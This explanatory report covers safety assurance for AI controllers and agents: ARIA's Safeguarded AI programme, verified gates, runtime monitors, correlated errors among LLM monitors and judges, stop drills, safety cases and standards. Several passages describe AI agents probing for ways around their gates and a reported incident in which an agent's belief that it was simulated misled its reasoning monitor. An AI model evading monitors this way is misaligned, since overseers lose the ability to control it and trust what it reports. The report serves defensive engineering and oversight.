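Some assumptions fail only during an emergency, as with the weak brakes in the earlier example. If one lightning strike shut down two sources that together supplied 2.6 gigawatts, the frequency would fall below 48.8 hertz in under two seconds, even with K at 120. Monitoring K gives no warning of such a strike, so the modellers have to estimate its probability correctly beforehand.

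### What the funded teams produced

ARIA (2024) planned to spend £5.4 million on a first phase of applications and £8.4 million on a second. Teams in the first phase were to find out what users needed and to draft models and specifications by hand, before the programme's tools existed. Nine teams won awards, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

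One of them, SAGEflex, worked on the grid. Led by the Oxford engineer Thomas Morstyn, it focuses on coordinating millions of electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries through learning agents that each make local decisions. The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* cites an estimate that this flexibility could save $270 billion in network costs worldwide by 2040, and says the industry has not adopted such agents because they lack safety guarantees. The team set out to write safety specifications, a graded series of test problems and a software platform for comparing solutions. These would be useful to anyone building the controller in the example above, but they are a long way from running one on a live grid.

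ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the most detail about SAILS, a team led by the start-up HASH that works on supplies of medicines. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library of mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and picked out the most promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test products. The programme's first thesis promised to demonstrate by the end of the programme, in at least one narrow domain, that AI could beat existing operations on both performance and robustness, but ARIA does not report such a result for SAILS.

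ARIA also funded 22 theory projects, many of them in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes their intended joint output as a single dissertation-length definition of the languages for world models, specifications and certificates. Such a language would have to express, in one model, differential equations for the frequency, probabilities for plant failures, and ranges for quantities to which nobody can assign probabilities.

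### The change of course

ARIA planned to give one organisation £18 million to do the programme's machine learning work. Applications were due on 1 October 2025 (ARIA, 2025), but by late November ARIA had cancelled the award. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, so many of the capabilities the money was meant to fund would probably be developed without it. Dalrymple already thought ARIA would probably reject every applicant, and ARIA cancelled the award after a colleague asked why they didn't just stop.

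This forecast looks right for proof-writing. Within a year, general-purpose models were producing the enormous software proofs described earlier. It is less clear that anyone else will do the other half of the job, training high-performing controllers in a form that a verifier can handle. AI companies compete on capability, and few of their customers ask for verifiable controllers.

In early 2026 ARIA also dropped the £8.4 million second phase of applications. It said AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". The original strategy depended on something like that hypothesis. Dalrymple had argued that governments and companies might agree to use the most powerful AI only behind gatekeepers if they believed this route would take less than 15 years and meanwhile yield more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI. Otherwise, each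 would do better by going ahead without the others.

Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, then took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. The second thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, appeared in May 2026 and states that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme will try to make society more resilient instead. The £18 million went to the tools, which are now meant to let fleets of AI agents write and check formal models and proofs.

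| Part of the programme | Plan in 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | A language and platform for models, specifications and certificates | Larger, with the £18 million added |
| Machine learning | One organisation trains models to build gatekeepers | Cancelled |
| Applications | Physical systems such as grids, in two phases | First phase only, then £22 million for cybersecurity |

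In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann explains why ARIA chose cybersecurity. AI that finds software flaws helps attackers and defenders about equally, but defenders also have to get a fix installed, and each fix removes only one flaw. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws. ARIA chose eight projects, whose targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on Android devices. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate red team attacks what they have verified, which should expose assumptions that the proofs leave out. The call closed on 1 July, so the teams have had at most five months.

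The second thesis still includes the main controller, monitor and backup, as one possible later application. Ammann now asks for a certificate that covers the behaviour of all three together, whereas the first thesis described certifying policies. This is an improvement because, in the grid example, the certificate would have to cover the ten minutes when the backup is getting ready, which a designer who had verified the two policies separately could easily mishandle.

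Cybersecurity work would protect parts of such a system but would not replace it. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first product was a formally verified firewall for connections between pieces of critical infrastructure. On a power grid, the firewall could stop an outsider from sending the monitor a false value of K, but it would not prevent a legitimate controller from keeping too little power in reserve.

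### Can guarantees reach the physical world?

In his essay against formal verification for AI safety, Andrew Dickson argues that nobody has complete rules for biology or accurate enough data about starting conditions. Others have raised other objections in talks and in the online discussion of Ammann's reply to critics.

One commenter asked how anybody would write a sound overapproximation of human psychology. The question matters even for a power grid. If a million car owners each switched on a 7-kilowatt charger within the same two seconds, demand would jump by 7 gigawatts, about four times what the batteries in the example can replace. A model that allowed for this surge would be sound, but no controller could meet the specification under it, so Ammann's point that a model can be accurate without being exact does not help much here. Ruling the surge out would require a claim about how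 people behave.

Engineers can also change the equipment to make the model true. If every charger waits for a random time before it starts, the jump becomes very unlikely however the owners behave. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 paper, suggests a similar approach for biology, in which a DNA-synthesis machine could refuse every sequence that is not on a biosafety board's approved list. The machine's check would then need no model of the human body, but the board would still need good judgement, and researchers would have to wait for approval of anything new.

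This works when the AI would cause harm through a machine, but not when it would do so by persuading people. Ammann excludes chatbots, yet defenders of the approach have also recommended it for AI that is too good at exploiting human psychology for people to deal with directly. The commenter asked whether such AI would be forbidden or confined to tasks that can be verified and, if confined, what share of valuable work would remain. The first thesis gives the 5% mentioned above as the share the strategy needed, but nobody has measured how much is available.

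Dickson's point about starting conditions is easier to answer. Dalrymple wanted guarantees that hold for every plausible starting condition, so that nobody has to know the true one. If the monitor's estimate of K can be wrong by 10, the switch to the backup happens at 120 instead of 110. The expensive backup runs more often, but the proof still holds. This approach fails for systems in which tiny differences grow quickly. Dalrymple's criteria for applications exclude those systems, along with any that are hard to measure or that scientists don't understand well. But the same thesis lists weather prediction, epidemics and robots among people as areas to explore. Some of these fit the criteria badly, so Dickson's objection still applies to them.

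Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whose talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* is among the best-known criticisms, took part in the workshop that produced the 2024 paper. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of monitoring a system while it runs, but remarks that it "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That is correct if the guarantee is unconditional. The guarantee in the grid example is conditional on K being at least 90, so a grid operator has good reason to want both the guarantee and a monitor that checks K.

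The remark is a stronger objection to the name. "Guaranteed safe" suggests that the one-in-a-million figure is the chance of a blackout, but the full risk also includes model failures that nothing catches. One researcher who works on the approach conceded in the same discussion that the name is a misnomer if the approach is only one imperfect layer of protection among several.

Hatfield-Dodds also called it "risible" to claim that anyone could verify non-trivial safety properties, and asked for a demonstration. The criticism is now much less convincing for software, because AI has since helped to verify kernels and libraries. It was too strong even for physical systems, since researchers had already proved a helicopter's geofence software correct and derived working monitors for small robots. But those systems are much simpler than a grid full of learning agents, and nobody has yet demonstrated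 such verification on anything of that size.

The objection that has held up best is Hatfield-Dodds's complaint that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when asked whether guarantees are feasible, but about the dangers of advanced AI in general when asked why they matter. Ammann replies that the approach was never meant to address every risk and deserves a place among several. That is a reasonable case for funding, but it does not close the gap between the domains advocates call feasible and the dangers they cite. A gatekeeper on the grid does not restrain an AI that somebody else is running without one, and ARIA, in explaining why it changed course, accepts that such AI will be widely available.

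ARIA moved from the grid to software because software gives results sooner, and it did not cite a failure of the mathematics on the grid as a reason. Dickson's objections are also weakest for software, because people wrote the rules and a computer can record its starting state exactly. The move therefore leaves untested whether a learned controller with a certificate, a monitor and a backup can run part of a real grid more cheaply than today's methods. Ammann leaves open whether to hold another call for applications in 2027, when the programme is due to end.

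## What the cases share, where they differ and how they could be assessed

None of the nine cases combines a learned controller, a proved bound, a monitor that tests the world model and an independent backup in one working system. Each has some of these parts, and the strength of the evidence varies widely.

| Case | What it checks | What counts as falsification | Reaction time | Fallback | Trusted base | Strength of evidence |
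|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | Predicted recovery path against the terrain | Little beyond the failure of a part it relies on | Acts about 1.5 seconds before the last chance | Roll level and pull up | Terrain map, navigation unit, the jet's known performance | Strong: years of service, at least 13 pilots saved |
| Monitors derived from proofs | Each command and each pair of sensor readings | Readings the model could not have produced | One control cycle, 0.1 to 0.2 seconds | Braking, as in the verified model | Sensors, prover cores, limit on deviation | Strong for the software, but tested only on slow robots and in simulation |
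| Statistical tests and Bayesian guardrails | Runs of outcomes, or the predicted harm of an action | Evidence against the model reaches a set limit | Often 100 or more cases | None for the tests; the guardrail blocks the action | Record of outcomes, list of theories | Theorems, small experiments |
| Driverless cars | Driving conditions, faults, collisions | Conditions outside the approved domain | About four seconds for the check that stopped the Cruise car | Stop in the lane or at the roadside | Perception, map, remote staff | Millions of miles, with failures that exposed shared faults |
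| Gates for software agents | Each tool call or command, often with its history | Usually nothing | Before the action takes effect | Refuse the action | Policy, kernel, translation of commands into actions | Proofs about policies, benchmark attacks |
| seL4 in a helicopter | Requests to the kernel, position against a geofence | Nothing for the kernel | Before a request takes effect | Fly on without the failed partition | Processor, boot code, devices with direct memory access | Strong: a proof and a six-week attack |
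| Chips and enclosures | Software at start-up, tampering, location | An unknown software hash or a broken enclosure | Milliseconds for tamper sensors | Erase keys or disable the chip | Root keys, chip maker, whoever signs the rules | Weak against a hostile owner |
| Emergency stops at AI laboratories | Model outputs and internal activity | For example, internet access in an offline test | 15 minutes to detect in September, up to 35 seconds to stop | Halt the job | Detectors, stop system, reviewers | Company figures, replays of past incidents |
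| Safeguarded AI's planned grid controller | A certificate and the readings it depends on | A reading outside the certificate's range | Ten minutes of warning in the invented example | A costlier, simpler controller | World model, specification, certificate checker | No physical demonstration |

The F-16 system, the agent gates and seL4 apply their rules reliably but do little to check whether the assumptions behind those rules still hold. Proof-derived monitors and statistical tests do check for broken assumptions but are less help in responding to them. Designers therefore need to combine methods from several cases. A car, for instance, needs a fast check on its brakes during each stop and a test of its fault rate over thousands of trips.

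### Choosing a response

When a monitor raises an alarm, the operator can narrow the system's permissions, hand control to a backup, stop the system, or rebuild and re-verify the model. These responses are listed roughly from least to most disruptive.

Narrowing permissions suits software agents and doubts that build up slowly. Tether, for example, stops an agent from uploading files once it has read confidential data, but lets it continue other work. Because a false alarm does little harm here, the monitor can act on weak evidence. But the designer must know which permissions depend on the assumption in doubt.

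Aircraft, power grids and moving cars need continuous control, so a backup must take over while recovery is still possible. Stopping works for training runs, most software agents and a car that has just hit something, but it works badly for a fleet of cars at traffic signals that have lost power.

A refuted model needs repair in every case, and repair may take from hours to months. The system should therefore already be in a safe state or under the control of a backup that engineers still have reason to trust. AI-written proofs can shorten re-verification, but engineers still need fresh data to test the new model.

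A sensible rule is to choose the mildest response that relies on none of the assumptions now in doubt. If weak brakes are detected when a car is 60 metres from a wall, slowing down at the measured braking rate avoids a collision. At 34 metres, no braking controller can prevent one, so the response should have been chosen earlier.

### Two monitors with a shared cause of failure

Suppose a monitor misses one dangerous event in 1,000. Two such monitors would both miss the same event one time in a million if their failures were independent. To allow for shared causes, engineers often use the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of a component's failures also disables its partner. If each monitor misses with probability p, the pair misses with probability

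βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.001 and β = 5%, shared causes contribute 50 in a million and coincidence contributes 0.9, for a total of about 51. A third monitor with the same weakness would reduce the total only to 50, while halving β would reduce it to 26.

Even a β of 5% may be optimistic. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (*Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, 2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They suggest β values of 11% to 20% for equipment such as shutdown valves, fire dampers and gas detectors, where an industry handbook had used 5% to 7%. At 15%, the pair of monitors would miss 151 events in a million. The installations also differed greatly, so an assessor should prefer the site's own data to a general figure.

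### What AI monitors have in common

Two monitors built on similar language models are likely to share training data, design and weaknesses. They may also read the same transcript and follow instructions from the same engineers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. This agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. As monitors become more accurate, they may therefore have a larger share of their remaining mistakes in common.

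Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 models judge the same claims. If two monitors have error rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With both error rates at 0.001 and a ρ of 0.05, the pair again misses 51 events in a million. But Gorbett and colleagues, using one method of reading the models' internal activity, measured an average ρ of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. At those values, the pair would miss 361 and 261 events in a million, respectively. The second monitor would catch only 64% or 74% of what the first missed, compared with 99.9% if their errors were independent.

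In their experiments, choosing models from different families hardly reduced shared mistakes. With that method, two models from the same family accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time, and two from different families did so 8.9% of the time. But each model erred often enough that correlation explained only about half of the shared errors. If errors were rarer, correlation would explain nearly all the shared ones, so using a different model family might help more. This is a calculation, not a measured result. The experiments did not measure correlation at error rates near one in 1,000, and errors that rare could well be the hard cases that fool every model.

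A larger panel does not solve the problem. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, where independence would predict fewer than one. *SynthAVE* (2026) got about 2.6 independent votes from 21 judge configurations, with a ρ of 0.36. At that correlation, even an unlimited panel would be worth only 2.8. These findings weaken one suggestion by Dalrymple and colleagues, who offer an ensemble of models that detect malicious inputs as a possible case in which independent failure rates multiply.

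An assessor can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues used pairs of claims in which exactly one is true, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error. This method gives only a minimum count, because the assessor cannot tell two models that both accept only the false claim from two models that are both right.

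Giving the second monitor different evidence is more promising than using a different model. A network sensor that registers outside connections has little in common with a language model that reads an agent's reasoning. In Anthropic's Mythos 5 incident, the agent's belief that its surroundings were simulated misled the monitor that read its reasoning, but it could not have changed what a sensor recorded.

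### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, it runs for t hours without failure with probability e^(−λt). To claim with 95% confidence that λ is below one in a billion, a tester needs a failure-free run so long that a system with a rate of one in a billion would achieve it only 5% of the time:

t = −ln(0.05) / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 billion hours

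This is about 342,000 years, or 34 years with 10,000 copies running at once. The 115,000 years mentioned earlier for airliners would give only an even chance of another billion hours without failure. The calculation uses the failure model from *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993).

Finding and fixing faults does not solve the problem, because the remaining faults take longer and longer to appear. Butler and Finelli examined a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed its bugs. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reduce the chance of failure in ten hours to one in a billion, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

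Redundancy does not solve this problem either, because the versions' independence would also need testing. Suppose each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. A tester who then assumed independence for a three-version system would estimate its failure rate at 3 failures per ten billion hours, more than 300 times too low. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs, and joint failures were far more common than independence predicted.

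Testing can do more for a gate that makes separate decisions quickly. Three million correct decisions on randomly chosen requests would support a claim of fewer than one error in a million, and at a millisecond each they would take 50 minutes. But the sample must resemble real requests, and no random sample represents the requests chosen by an agent that keeps searching for a way past the gate. A proof that covers every request avoids this problem.

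Engineering theory made a similar difference to bridge safety. Dalrymple and colleagues cite estimates that about 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better understanding later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade.

### How a safety case would join the evidence

An AI agent might maintain a company's servers while a gate on a separate small computer checks its actions, two monitors observe it, and a central system can stop it. A safety case would divide the claim that this arrangement is safe enough into smaller claims and support each with suitable evidence.

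| Claim | Main evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The policy forbids the harmful actions | Expert review, known bad requests, a search for empty rules | A harm that nobody listed |
| The gate enforces the policy | A machine-checked proof | The proof's model of the machine |
| This computer runs that gate | Attestation and a reproducible build | A stolen signing key |
| The agent has no other route to the servers | Network tests and attacks by a red team | A channel that nobody tried |
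| The monitors notice violations in time | Planted violations and an analysis of shared causes | Violations unlike the planted ones |
| The stop works | Drills | Larger fleets or unusual conditions |

All the evidence must apply to the same system. The proof must cover the source code from which engineers built the attested file, and the red team must attack that version. If the company changes the agent's tools, the proof may still be valid while the claim about other routes becomes false. The safety case should therefore give an expiry date and list the changes and observations that would end approval sooner.

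A drill should begin with a planted violation and measure the time from the violation until the last agent stops. Some drills should come without warning, involve the full fleet, or take place while part of the stop system is broken. Staff should also practise the clean-up that follows a halt.

It takes 299 successful drills in a row to support a 99% success rate with 95% confidence. Automatic drills on harmless test jobs, run once an hour, could reach that number in under two weeks. Weekly drills that involve staff would take almost six years. This favours an automatic stop, with people deciding afterwards whether to restart.

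The assessor also has to add up the remaining doubts. With 99% confidence in each of the six claims, confidence that all six are true could be as low as 94%. Proving that the gate's failure rate is one in a million does not remove the remaining doubt of up to 6%.

### What the standards require

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, assigns each safety function one of four safety integrity levels. For a function that is seldom needed, the strictest level requires a failure probability below 100 in a million. The monitor pair with 51 in a million would meet this limit, but the pair with 261 would not. Meeting the limit would not be enough to reach that level, because the standard also sets requirements for how engineers specify, build and check the system.

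The 2010 edition is still in force. Voting on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). According to IEC (2026), the new edition introduces required levels of independence for assurance work, adds requirements on common-cause failures in hardware and clarifies those on formal methods in software.

The draft sorts AI software into three classes, roughly by how far established safety methods apply to it. BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* explains that the standard covers class I on its own and class II when combined with a further specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, it mentions only the hardware that runs the software. A company could still use such software as the untrusted part of a larger system. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*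 states that the planned specification includes requirements for non-AI safety functions that keep an AI system safe. Simplex uses this arrangement. One part of the specification was still a committee draft in April 2026.

UL 4600, an American standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, requires a safety case. Its third edition, published in March 2023, added lorries. UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* calls the requirements necessary but "possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case, so passing an audit does not prove that the product is safe.

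Aviation's standard for machine learning, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is still a draft. SAE International (2025) was aiming for June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives a target of 31 December. According to The Air Current, the first version will cover only models that learned from labelled examples and no longer change. EUROCAE plans a separate analysis of reinforcement learning for June 2027. Until then, a controller trained by trial and error fits the ASTM approach better, which surrounds an unassured function with assured parts.

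The safety standards' limited coverage of security is a serious gap for AI agents. IEC 61508 requires engineers to consider malicious actions in their hazard analysis but leaves the detailed requirements to other standards, and UL 4600 leaves most of information security outside its scope. An agent that looks for ways around its gate behaves like an attacker who is already inside the system, so its assessor needs security standards as well.

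### Who could inspect

Certification bodies such as the German TÜVs already assess components under IEC 61508 (Gofore, *Understanding IEC 61508*, 2025), so they would be well placed to examine a gate, its kernel or a backup controller. METR and Redwood Research have more relevant experience with AI agents, but their work at the laboratories has mostly concerned past incidents and depends on the companies' cooperation. Regulators such as NHTSA can investigate accidents and oversee recalls. Assessing a combined system would probably take a team with all of these skills.

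UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, but the assessor may work for the manufacturer and mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, by a principal contributor to the standard. The development team does the deeper technical assessment itself. This seems too weak for an AI laboratory whose own monitors produce most of the evidence. Outside inspectors should be able to read the original logs, plant their own test violations and order a stop drill without warning.
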